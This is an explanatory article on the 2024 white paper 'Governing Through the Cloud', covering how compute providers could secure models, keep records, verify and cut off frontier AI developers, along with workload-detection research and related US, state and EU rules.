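# "Governing Through the Cloud": Compute Providers as Intermediaries in AI Regulation

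## The proposal and how it was researched

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by eight researchers, proposes regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the help of the companies that supply its computing power. It argues that these companies should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities for the AI that customers build and run on their machines. They would protect AI systems from theft, record who uses large amounts of computing power, check what those customers do with it and, in some cases, cut them off. Banks already do something similar to help governments stop money laundering.

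"Governing Through the Cloud" responds to a gap in enforcement. In early 2024 the European Union was completing its AI Act, and the United States had Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. The authors thought neither came with practical ways to check compliance, such as spot checks. Governments relied largely on what AI companies reported about themselves, and those companies had growing reasons to obscure the results. Compute providers run the machines, so they have their own information about some of the same activity. The authors wanted regulators to use that information alongside existing rules for developers.

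### Why developers rent computing power

Researchers call computing power "compute". They measure it as a rate, in operations per second, or as a total of operations, where one operation is typically a single multiplication or addition. Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, requires very large amounts of compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months.

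No single chip can do that work in a useful time, so developers divide a training run, in which a model learns from a large body of data, among tens of thousands of AI accelerators. These are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. They have to exchange data throughout the run, which with 2024 technology meant putting them close together on a very fast network, in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to keep them all working for weeks or months.

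Most developers cannot sensibly build and maintain their own data centre, and a company that operates many chips can run each one more cheaply. So they rent computing power, usually over a network. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and it is one part of cloud computing. The largest sellers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. When the white paper came out, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, almost every start-up working on advanced AI had made a similar deal with a large US technology company, including Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion.

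Hardware is also easier for a government to track than algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy. A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide, its owner can refuse access to it, and its capacity can be measured.

### Intermediaries and the four roles

A regulatory intermediary is a private body that helps a regulator apply rules to others. For example, the law requires airlines to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding after specified violations. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit flows of money.

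The banking precedent also shows what can go wrong. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Complying with rules on financial crime cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. The main reason to expect a lighter burden in computing is that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can take deposits. Each typically serves several AI developers and can identify the relevant customers by the scale of their use.

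Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers, their term for companies that make large-scale computing power available for AI. As a securer, a provider helps protect customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps data on how much compute each large customer has used, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to its developer after an incident. The role of verifier takes more active work. If a developer stated that it had trained several small models and therefore owed the government no report, for example, the provider would compare that statement with the developer's actual pattern of compute use. As an enforcer, a provider withholds compute from a developer that lacks a required licence, though legislators would first have to create the licence.

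Security differs somewhat from the other roles. A provider that guards a model is doing what its customer pays for, whereas in the other roles it supplies information about the customer or acts as a check on it. This may be why the paper's thesis has two parts, providing secure infrastructure and serving as an intermediary.

### What security would involve

The most valuable thing in a frontier data centre is usually a file of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. "Governing Through the Cloud" also calls for protecting the model's design, the algorithms behind it and the training data. It addresses disruption as well, since an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services that depend on it.

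Providers and customers already divide responsibility for security. The provider protects the premises with locks, guards and cameras. It installs security updates in the firmware (the software built into the hardware), disposes safely of old equipment, limits which staff can reach the machines, and keeps each customer's resources isolated from the others'. It also runs the firewalls and other network defences. The customer is responsible for what it controls: the data it collects or generates, the training of its employees, and the rules on who may access what. Many providers offer tools to help, such as encrypted storage and systems for managing user access, often at no extra charge, but the customer has to use them properly.

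The authors judged that a developer is probably safe from most opportunists, who look for easy openings, if it and its compute provider both follow good practice. They called the same measures "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups. Such attackers can persist, and a frontier model is worth the effort because of its commercial value and what someone could do with it. The authors cited successful attacks on cloud companies and work by Nevo and colleagues on the theft of AI models. These are expert judgements, as the authors did not test any provider's defences.

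"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes a higher legal security standard for any provider whose infrastructure can train a frontier model. Data centres that hold American health records or arms-related data already work under special security rules, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. A government could attach the new standard to a provider's registration or to a licence to buy AI chips. One provider's security improvements would then benefit every developer that rents from it, but a breach at that provider could expose several developers at once.

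### Who falls within the scheme

The proposal covers only customers working at frontier scale, which "Governing Through the Cloud" associates with workloads (computing tasks) costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The proposal excludes individuals and ordinary businesses, who make up most of a provider's customers.

The proposal covers companies that supply compute to themselves, such as Meta, which runs large data centres mainly for its own use. Without this provision, a developer could escape oversight by building its own facility or by declaring that it was not a "customer". Partly for this reason, "Governing Through the Cloud" uses the term "compute provider" rather than "cloud provider". It concedes that a company is a poor check on itself and that in-house facilities would need more outside scrutiny.

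The paper excludes services that offer access to a pre-configured AI model, such as a chatbot that a business pays to query. A service qualifies if the customer can decide what the hardware runs, and some platform services allow enough freedom for this.

These limits keep the proposal narrow and leave real risks to other rules. The core scheme does not cover users' misuse of a finished model, or specialised models that are dangerous without being large. A model does not always need much compute to be capable. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield noted that AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins after training on fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4.

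### How the authors researched it

The white paper was the third step in about five months of research. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for anyone using compute above a high threshold. Banks use these checks to establish who their clients are. Egan and Heim admitted that providers often cannot tell what a customer is doing with the hardware. In an appendix, they promised later work on whether signals such as network traffic could distinguish training a model from its everyday use.

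On 15 December 2023, the same two researchers responded to a US Commerce Department request for comments with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). They drew explicitly on their KYC paper and argued that a government can control rented compute more precisely than exported chips. The white paper followed on 13 March 2024 and was revised on 26 March. It cites both earlier documents, expands the single duty to identify customers into the four roles, and addresses the technical question that the appendix left open.

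That question required engineering expertise, and Noa Zilberman and Michael Osborne belonged to Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The other authors came mostly from policy institutes and schools of government or politics, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security and the Harvard Kennedy School. According to a note in the paper, individual authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

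The authors interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024 to learn what providers know about their customers. The interviews indicated that providers often already collect technical data about customers' workloads to run their services better. The authors also read the privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs. They called this a representative sample, but none of the six is Chinese, although the paper counts Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the hyperscalers. The paper does use research that Alibaba published on its own computing clusters.

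From this material and the technical literature, the authors rated how feasible each role was with the tools of the time. They rated record keeping and closing a customer's account as highly feasible, security as feasible against low-end threats, and identity checks as likely to be feasible if the process was rigorous enough. They judged that providers could probably recognise the largest training runs and estimate their size. Providers could not check the particular code or data in a workload without looking at it directly, which the authors regarded as unacceptable.

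A case study of the United States then compared these roles with Executive Order 14110. It identified the duties the order had begun to give providers and the further powers a full scheme would need. The authors described their discussion as "not a comprehensive policy blueprint ready for implementation". They wanted to argue for particular roles and start a debate, and they largely left the international legal questions to others.

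Research of this kind can establish that a provider holds a certain type of record or routinely uses a technical control. The ratings for record keeping and account closure are therefore well founded, because providers do both every day. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Six interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and the paper reports neither the questions nor how the team chose the companies. A privacy policy sets out what a company may collect, which may differ from what it actually stores. The team also ran no experiments, so it could not say how often a provider would misjudge a real customer or how easily a determined one could hide. No such scheme was in operation, so the team could not observe what one would cost or how many customers would move abroad to avoid it.

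### Use by other researchers

Later researchers have mostly used the paper as a reference on what providers can observe. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda by Anka Reuel and colleagues published four months later, cited it for the range of data that providers hold. The agenda lists as unsolved the problem of using those data to judge workloads reliably, especially when a customer is trying to mislead the provider. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) credits the paper with an extensive discussion of methods for doing this and adapts one of its figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, still describes robustness against deliberate deception as undemonstrated.

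Some publications cite the white paper in support of more ambitious schemes than its own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it as recommending that providers report developers' compute use, but in many cases the white paper would have providers keep this data until existing legal powers required disclosure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI, cites the white paper in support of chips that log their own use and send the results to overseers. The white paper leaves such devices to other researchers.

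*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which judged in 2024 that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy. Heim and colleagues argued that European data protection law protects people far more than companies, and frontier customers are companies. This answers the objection only in part, because the 2023 KYC scheme would have collected the birth dates and home addresses of a customer's owners and key personnel.

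*Beyond Training* (2026) restates the four roles and suggests that record keeping and identity checks could also apply to inference, the running of finished models. It also reports a counter-argument from a writer named Alexander that capable models whose weights anyone can download make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. This argument is strongest against the oversight of deployment, since people can run such a model in many places. Training a frontier model, however, still requires a great deal of compute.

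Lawyers have begun to use the idea of the compute provider as an intermediary. *From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract for a 2026 law conference, applies it to the question of how states could meet their duties to prevent AI-enabled harm to other states. The abstract lists the white paper in its bibliography but cites the 2023 KYC paper for the idea. None of these works traces a government's rule to the white paper.

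Related work by the same researchers is more visible in teaching than the white paper. An AI safety course at MIT lists the KYC paper among the further readings for its governance session (*Week 7*) but omits the white paper. For the compute governance class in their Stanford course, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Persily, Reich and colleagues assigned a workshop report that Heim co-wrote.

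## What a provider can learn about a customer's AI work

Heim and colleagues divide verification into four checks: who the customer is, what kind of workload it is running, how much compute the workload uses, and whether its code and data are what the customer says they are. A provider can attempt the first three mostly with information it already has. The fourth needs the customer's cooperation and special hardware.

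### Who the customer is

The identity check comes from Egan and Heim's KYC scheme. It would apply above a threshold of total compute, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They could lower it if training became more efficient, because a dangerous model would then need less compute, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

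A customer above the threshold would supply its registration documents and tax number, name its directors, and explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for. It would also identify its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim borrowed the US Treasury's definition of the term, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check the answers against government registries and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, having unclear funding, transferring large amounts of data to a country of concern, or requesting far more compute than developers were using for the best existing models.

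A provider learns a customer's total compute use only as the customer uses the hardware, so it could discover too late that someone had crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less compute than the threshold and frontier developers use far more. An order large enough to reach the threshold also usually involves negotiation with sales staff, which gives the provider advance notice.

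Customers can lie about who they are. They can hide behind shell companies, and AI tools already make convincing fake identity documents. "Governing Through the Cloud" recommends borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client and its owners. This would be too expensive to do for ordinary cloud customers but is realistic for the few doing frontier AI work. Nobody has tested how often it would expose a false identity among cloud customers. US financial regulators have struggled with shell companies for years, which suggests that a determined customer with money would sometimes avoid detection.

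### What kind of work it is running

A rule about training does not apply to a company that is only running a finished model for its users, so the provider needs some way to tell the two apart. This is workload classification. The first clue is the order itself. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a very fast network was probably planning a large training run. The number of hours then shows whether such a run was possible. For anything more precise, the provider has to look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues considered what each type of information can indicate and how easily a customer could disguise it:

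| Information | What it can indicate | Difficulty of disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware requested | Whether the customer could train a frontier model | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours in use | The largest workload that was possible | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps training or inference | Possible, at substantial cost |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working together, and in what pattern | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost |
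| Activity of chip cores and memory | Steady use suggests training, variable use suggests inference | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost |

Measurements from working data centres support the idea that training and inference differ in how they use power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud facilities in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, because the chips all peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

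"Governing Through the Cloud" describes a four-step process for using such signals. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, a list that may be short. It then runs or simulates known workloads on each one and records the technical data. Next, it uses these records to set thresholds or train a machine-learning classifier, and tests the results. Finally, it applies the method to real customers by confirming their identity, asking them to declare what they are running, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigating cases where that result is uncertain.

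The main evidence that providers could classify customers' workloads came from records of more than 3,000 workloads run on AI accelerators at the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system. Classifiers trained on these records were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. A regulator would ask a somewhat different question, and Heim and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that the figure would carry over to commercial use. The Supercloud researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more standardised software and data than real customers would use. The tests covered few hardware configurations and scales. And a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

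When unreported training runs are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 2,000 large workloads in a year, and four are training runs that customers should have reported but didn't. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the other workloads, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it also catches all four unreported runs, only about one alert in 26 will be correct. The provider can reduce false reports by checking only customers with enough hardware for a reportable training run, and by asking questions about an alert before reporting anyone.

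*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) answers some of these doubts. It tested 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip, using only standard readings such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying training, and did almost as well or better on a type of chip it had not seen before. This deals with much of the worry about hardware variety, although the largest machines had eight chips and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. The researchers also still ran all the workloads themselves. The false-alarm rate was 3.06%, which would give the invented provider about 61 false alarms a year.

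The same team disguised some of the training. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises when they were new to the classifier. The classifier also depends on readings that have not been falsified. A cloud provider can usually trust its own instruments, but an outside regulator cannot assume that readings from a developer that owns its data centre are genuine.

One solution is to measure from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip and sensor for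 a narrower test, similar to the last step of the white paper's process, of whether the chip's behaviour matched what the customer declared. Kimpson's system learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if the rate were right, a provider monitoring 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so it would have to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that the system can fail without warning if the original recording of declared work is corrupt.

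A power meter for a whole building might detect AI training without a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the cycle in simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The method has not been tested on measurements from a real facility, and other work with a similar power cycle would also trigger a detection.

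Reinforcement learning may make classification harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from how well they scored. Producing the attempts is inference, so one training job can contain long stretches of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification relies on training and inference having distinct technical patterns, which may converge. The concern is plausible, but none of the three 2026 experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall.

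### How much compute it uses

Compute accounting avoids some of this difficulty, because a provider can estimate the size of a customer's work without knowing what kind of work it is. The basic calculation is:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and it can assume or measure utilisation. The most direct measurement comes from counters inside the chip that record the operations it performs. Providers rarely collect these readings for an individual customer, and doing so is difficult when the customer rents a bare machine and controls all the software. Power use and data traffic give rougher estimates.

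Heim and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the threshold of 10^26 operations in the since-revoked Executive Order 14110. In a footnote, they estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks too high. The fastest version of the H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for standard (dense) 16-bit calculations, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

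60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.57 × 10^26

This fleet would reach the threshold in about 57 days, and about 38,000 chips could reach it in 90 days. The footnote would be correct if utilisation were about 22%, but the paper does not give the peak rate used, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The difference would matter to a provider that used the number of chips as a quick test, because a customer with 40,000 H100s would appear to be safely below the threshold but could cross it in 86 days.

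The peak rate also depends on the number format, since chips can process shorter formats faster. A provider that assumes 16-bit work will underestimate the computation done by a customer who uses a shorter format.

A customer's total also includes much more than one training run. Egan and Heim noted that developers' experiments before the final run could use two to four times as much compute as the run itself. The total is therefore an upper limit on the compute used for any one run with that provider. If it is below the threshold, the customer cannot have trained a model above the threshold there. If it is above, the provider needs classification, or an explanation from the customer, to work out what the compute was for. Even so, accounting is more reliable than classification because it starts from records that customers can hardly falsify. It also works much the same way for reinforcement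 learning.

### What code and data it uses

Some rules depend on what a workload contains. Executive Order 14110, for example, had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider cannot tell from power use or network traffic what kind of data a customer is training on. Its contracts also generally prevent it from looking at a customer's code and data without permission, unless it needs to do so to keep its systems working or obey a legal order.

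Confidential computing might allow a customer to prove a particular fact without showing the provider anything else. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the owner of the machine cannot read. When a program starts there, the hardware produces a signed record of the software loaded. An outsider can check the signed record to confirm that the right program is running, and then trust its answer. In principle, an agreed program could check whether a training dataset contains biological sequences and output only a yes or no. A developer could use the same method to prove that it had run a required safety test.

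Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors already had the necessary hardware, but that nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. Since then, most of the visible progress has been in inference. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which models and software it has approved, in a form that outsiders can verify. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods slow a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newer systems also protect work spread across several chips by encrypting the links between them.

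Proving facts about training is much harder than protecting a conversation with a finished model, because the proof for a frontier training run would have to cover tens of thousands of chips. *PAL\*M* (2026) offers a framework for proving facts about datasets and training on a combination of ordinary processors and AI chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about older chips without built-in protection, describes full-scale training inside protected hardware as often impractical. It proposes doing the heavy calculation on ordinary chips and having a small protected processor repeat random samples of it.

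Wider use of confidential computing could leave providers knowing less about their customers, because companies buy it to keep providers from seeing their workloads. It helps a regulator only when the customer has a duty, or a good reason, to produce a proof about a workload. That proof cannot show that the customer has no other workloads, so the provider would still have to account for the rest of the customer's compute.

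### Work split between providers

A threshold gives customers a reason to divide their work into parts that each stay below it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to spread their money over several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run between compute providers. A provider can add up a customer's use across its own data centres fairly easily, but it cannot see what the customer is doing elsewhere.

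Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days averages about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. A provider that hosts only one month of the run will record a total below the 10^26 threshold but can still notice that the customer is computing at that rate.

This is less useful if several providers host parts of the run at the same time, because each sees only a fraction of the speed. The providers would have to compare records. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, although US authorities have accepted that companies can share information about cybersecurity threats. The comparison also depends on the identity check, because a customer registered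 under two unconnected names will not appear as a match.

"Governing Through the Cloud" argues that structuring, or splitting a training run among providers to keep each share below the threshold, would be impractical because a developer would need more than ten providers. This assumes that the threshold is just above the largest existing models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much compute. The arithmetic is right for a run of that size, since ten equal shares would each reach the threshold. But a run only 1.5 times the threshold would need just two providers, so the argument fails for runs slightly over the threshold, which the law would cover equally.

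Egan and Heim's early warnings partly close this gap. If a developer splits a run above the threshold between two providers, at least one must host more than half the threshold amount, which would trigger the 50% warning. The warning is less reliable when the developer uses more than two providers.

Distributed training further weakens the white paper's argument, because newer methods let chips at distant sites train one model with much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make structuring significantly more feasible, and that providers will struggle to detect it unless they share information. The paper leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt structuring.

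The effect on classification is less certain. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that used several chips in one server, including training they had disguised, but they did not test a run spread over distant data centres. They also point out that a 2025 proposal by Seferis and Fist for catching structuring relies on each provider classifying its own workloads correctly. Classification errors would therefore make structuring harder to catch.

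*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet companies to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might avoid detection. They could also monitor smaller clusters, but that would be more intrusive and affect many more customers.

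## Reporting, cutting off access and supervising the providers

Suppose that a US developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and tells the provider that it is training five separate models at once, each on 8,000 chips. At 34% utilisation, each run would use about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, well below a reporting threshold of 10^26. The customer's total of about 1.05 × 10^26 matches five such runs, so compute accounting gives no reason to doubt this account. But the network data show that all 40,000 chips have been exchanging data with one another since the first day, as they would in one large run. Five separate runs should produce traffic only within each group of 8,000 chips.

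Under Heim and colleagues' proposed scheme, the provider would ask the developer to explain, as a bank asks a customer about a suspicious payment. The developer might produce logs of the five runs and a technical reason for the shared traffic. If the developer could not, the provider would refer the case to the regulator, which could investigate the developer directly. The provider might also restrict the developer's compute in the meantime.

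The run would cross the threshold on about day 86, so a provider that checked only the final bill would discover the mismatch only after the model had been trained. Closing the account then would not undo the training, because the developer could have copied the weights elsewhere. A provider that compared the traffic with the declaration in the first week could act before most of the training had taken place.

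"Governing Through the Cloud" also suggests a check before training starts. The provider would withhold the compute until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained any approval it needed. This check works only if the developer admits to planning a large run, so it would miss the developer in this example, which has declared five small ones.

### Records, reports and restrictions

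Heim and colleagues would often have providers keep records but not send them to the government until a warrant or similar legal power required disclosure. Regulators could ask for high-level figures on compute use, while the detailed records would stay confidential unless they were needed for an investigation or court case. Governments could also receive anonymous statistics on the whole market to help them plan. Providers would report automatically only in special cases, such as a very large training run or reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

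This protects ordinary commercial information, but the regulator must then rely on the provider to judge what is suspicious. "Governing Through the Cloud" therefore suggests spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. If a capable model appeared that nobody had reported, a regulator could also ask providers to search their past records.

The white paper also separates verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence, without detecting anything itself, or it might detect a violation that leads to a prosecution while the account stays open. Keeping these decisions separate has practical value because false alarms could mean that automatic cut-offs mainly hit innocent customers, and interrupting a frontier training run is expensive. The provider has milder options, such as slowing the customer's access, reducing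 the number of chips or stopping a single workload. The paper says that powers to halt work should come with an appeals process. Legislators would have to decide who pays when a provider stops a lawful run by mistake.

### Closing an account and blocking a model

Providers can already close a customer's account because they control the hardware and the software that gives access to it, and they routinely use these controls. To cut off a customer, they need to know only which machines it is using, not what it is running.

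Blocking one particular model is much harder. Suppose a regulator withdraws approval for a model, and the developer runs it on the same cluster as several lawful ones. The provider may be able to tell that the chips are doing inference, but it can't identify the model from power and traffic readings. It would have to inspect the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues rated this enforcement as not currently possible without such access, although they thought further technical work might change that. Confidential computing could help if the customer had to prove which model it was running before the provider would host it.

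Without such a proof, the provider would have to either trust the customer to remove the model or close the customer's whole account, including services that other businesses might rely on. Neither would stop the developer from running the model at another provider. A ban would have to cover every large provider to be effective, and even then it would not cover smaller private machines.

### What Washington asked of providers

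Executive Order 14110 gave compute providers two sets of reporting duties. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about US industry, companies had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. The cluster in the example has 40,000, so it would not have had to be reported, even though it could pass the training threshold within 90 days. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the limit would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

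The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Under this power, US providers had to report foreign customers that trained very large models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department set out the details in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This proposed rule combined the AI order with Executive Order 13984, a cybersecurity order that President Trump issued in January 2021.

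The proposal would have required US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers to establish the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. The Commerce Department could have ordered providers to restrict an account, or all access from a jurisdiction, where there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large models that could aid such activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses.

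A provider had to report a run only if it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this covered awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, and that Commerce could infer it from wilful blindness. The standard meant that providers didn't have to search for reportable runs. It could also have discouraged them from building a good classifier, because looking more closely would give them more knowledge and therefore more duties.

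Neither the order nor the proposal would have required the provider to report the US developer in the example. Domestic developers reported on themselves, and this was the main gap Heim and colleagues wanted to fill. They proposed extending identity checks and verification to domestic customers at frontier scale. They also wanted a power to halt training or deployment, as part of a wider system that might include licences for developers and risk assessments before training and release.

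Most of these measures would need new legislation. The emergency powers cover only dealings with foreigners and depend on the president continuing to declare an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government ask companies for information, but "Governing Through the Cloud" argues that this falls short of a standing system for checking what they report.

### What became of the order and the proposed rule

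President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The 2021 cybersecurity order remained in force, and a presidential notice in March 2026 still listed it among the measures against foreign cyber threats (Federal Register, 2026). The customer-identification part of the proposal is therefore still supported by an existing order. The part about reporting training runs would probably need a new legal basis, because the order that called for it was revoked.

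Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of either part. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. A US provider so far has no duty under the 2024 proposal, then, to identify its foreign customers or report their training runs. The export rule of November 2026 is a separate measure with a different regulatory number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the export rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

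US rules now include a narrower KYC requirement, for chip exports. Since January 2026, a company seeking a licence to send certain AI chips to China or Macau has had to show that the recipient will screen its own remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that if the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify, among other things, that weights trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without permission. These conditions restrict access to US technology but do not help a regulator check what a US developer has reported about its own models.

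### The states regulate developers

California came closer to the white paper's scheme with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the company operating the large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The company would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

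These duties would have applied to domestic as well as foreign customers, and the shutdown requirement would have prepared the provider for enforcement. The bill did not require the provider to compare the customer's stated intentions with its technical data, so the developer in the example might still have appeared to be training five small models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

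California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and leaves out the cluster provision. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

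An auditor gives regulators a check that the other two states lack, but the auditor will probably see much of the evidence through the developer's systems. A provider's billing records could help the auditor confirm that the developer had disclosed all its large training runs. None of the three laws makes providers a regular source of such evidence.

The EU's AI Act also places its duties on developers. It uses a compute threshold to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and regulates the companies that put those models on the market. The Act calls these companies "providers", meaning providers of models rather than compute. Congress does not appear to have required compute providers to monitor AI developers either.

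### Privacy and the US Constitution

The US Constitution limits what the government could make providers look for. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, considers the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects free speech.

The Fourth Amendment restrains a private company only when it acts for the government. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for known images of child abuse, because the law required it to report such images if it found them but not to search for them. Lu thinks the 2024 proposed rule would have survived a Fourth Amendment challenge for the same reason. The white paper's verification role is more open to one, because a provider would be looking for undeclared training on the government's instructions.

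A customer who challenged the provider's checks would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. US courts generally find none in routine business records, such as the telephone numbers a person has dialled, and Lu expects courts to treat compute metrics the same way. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in encrypted training data, because they chose to encrypt it and the provider has promised not to look at it. Courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud.

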